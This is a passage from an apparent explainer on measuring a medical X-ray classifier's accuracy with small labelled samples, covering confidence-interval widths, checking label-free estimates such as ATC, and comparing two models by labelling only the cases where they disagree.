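| Accuracy in the sample | Interval with 100 labels | Interval with 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% to 60% | 47% to 53% |
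| 80% | 72% to 88% | 77.5% to 82.5% |
| 90% | 84% to 96% | 88% to 92% |

These intervals need no assumption about how the target differs from the source. For a model with 80% accuracy, an estimate from 100 labels is off by about 3 percentage points on average, less than half the average error of Li and colleagues' method. With 1,000 labels, the average error is about 1 point, similar to ATC's on ImageNet's natural shifts, where ATC works best.

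A small labelled sample can also show whether to trust a label-free estimate. If ATC predicts 85% accuracy but the model gets only 60 of 100 labelled X-rays right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 50% to 70%, so ATC's estimate is clearly too high. A hundred labels would not reliably reveal an error of 5 percentage points.

To choose between two models, the hospital should label only the X-rays on which they disagree, because when they give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong. Suppose they disagree on 10% of the X-rays, and the hospital labels 100 of these. The first model is right on 60, the second on 30, and neither on 10. The first is then more accurate by 0.1 × (60 − 30) = 3 points, give or take 1.8. With 100 labels spread over all the X-rays, the uncertainty would be about 6 points, too much to tell which model is better.

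A random sample gives an imprecise estimate of a model's accuracy on rare groups. If 2% of patients belong to a group for which a shortcut fails, a random sample of 1,000 labelled X-rays will include only about 20 from that group, and a measured accuracy of 80% in that group is uncertain by about 18 percentage points in either direction. A hospital that suspects such a shortcut needs to label extra X-rays from that group.
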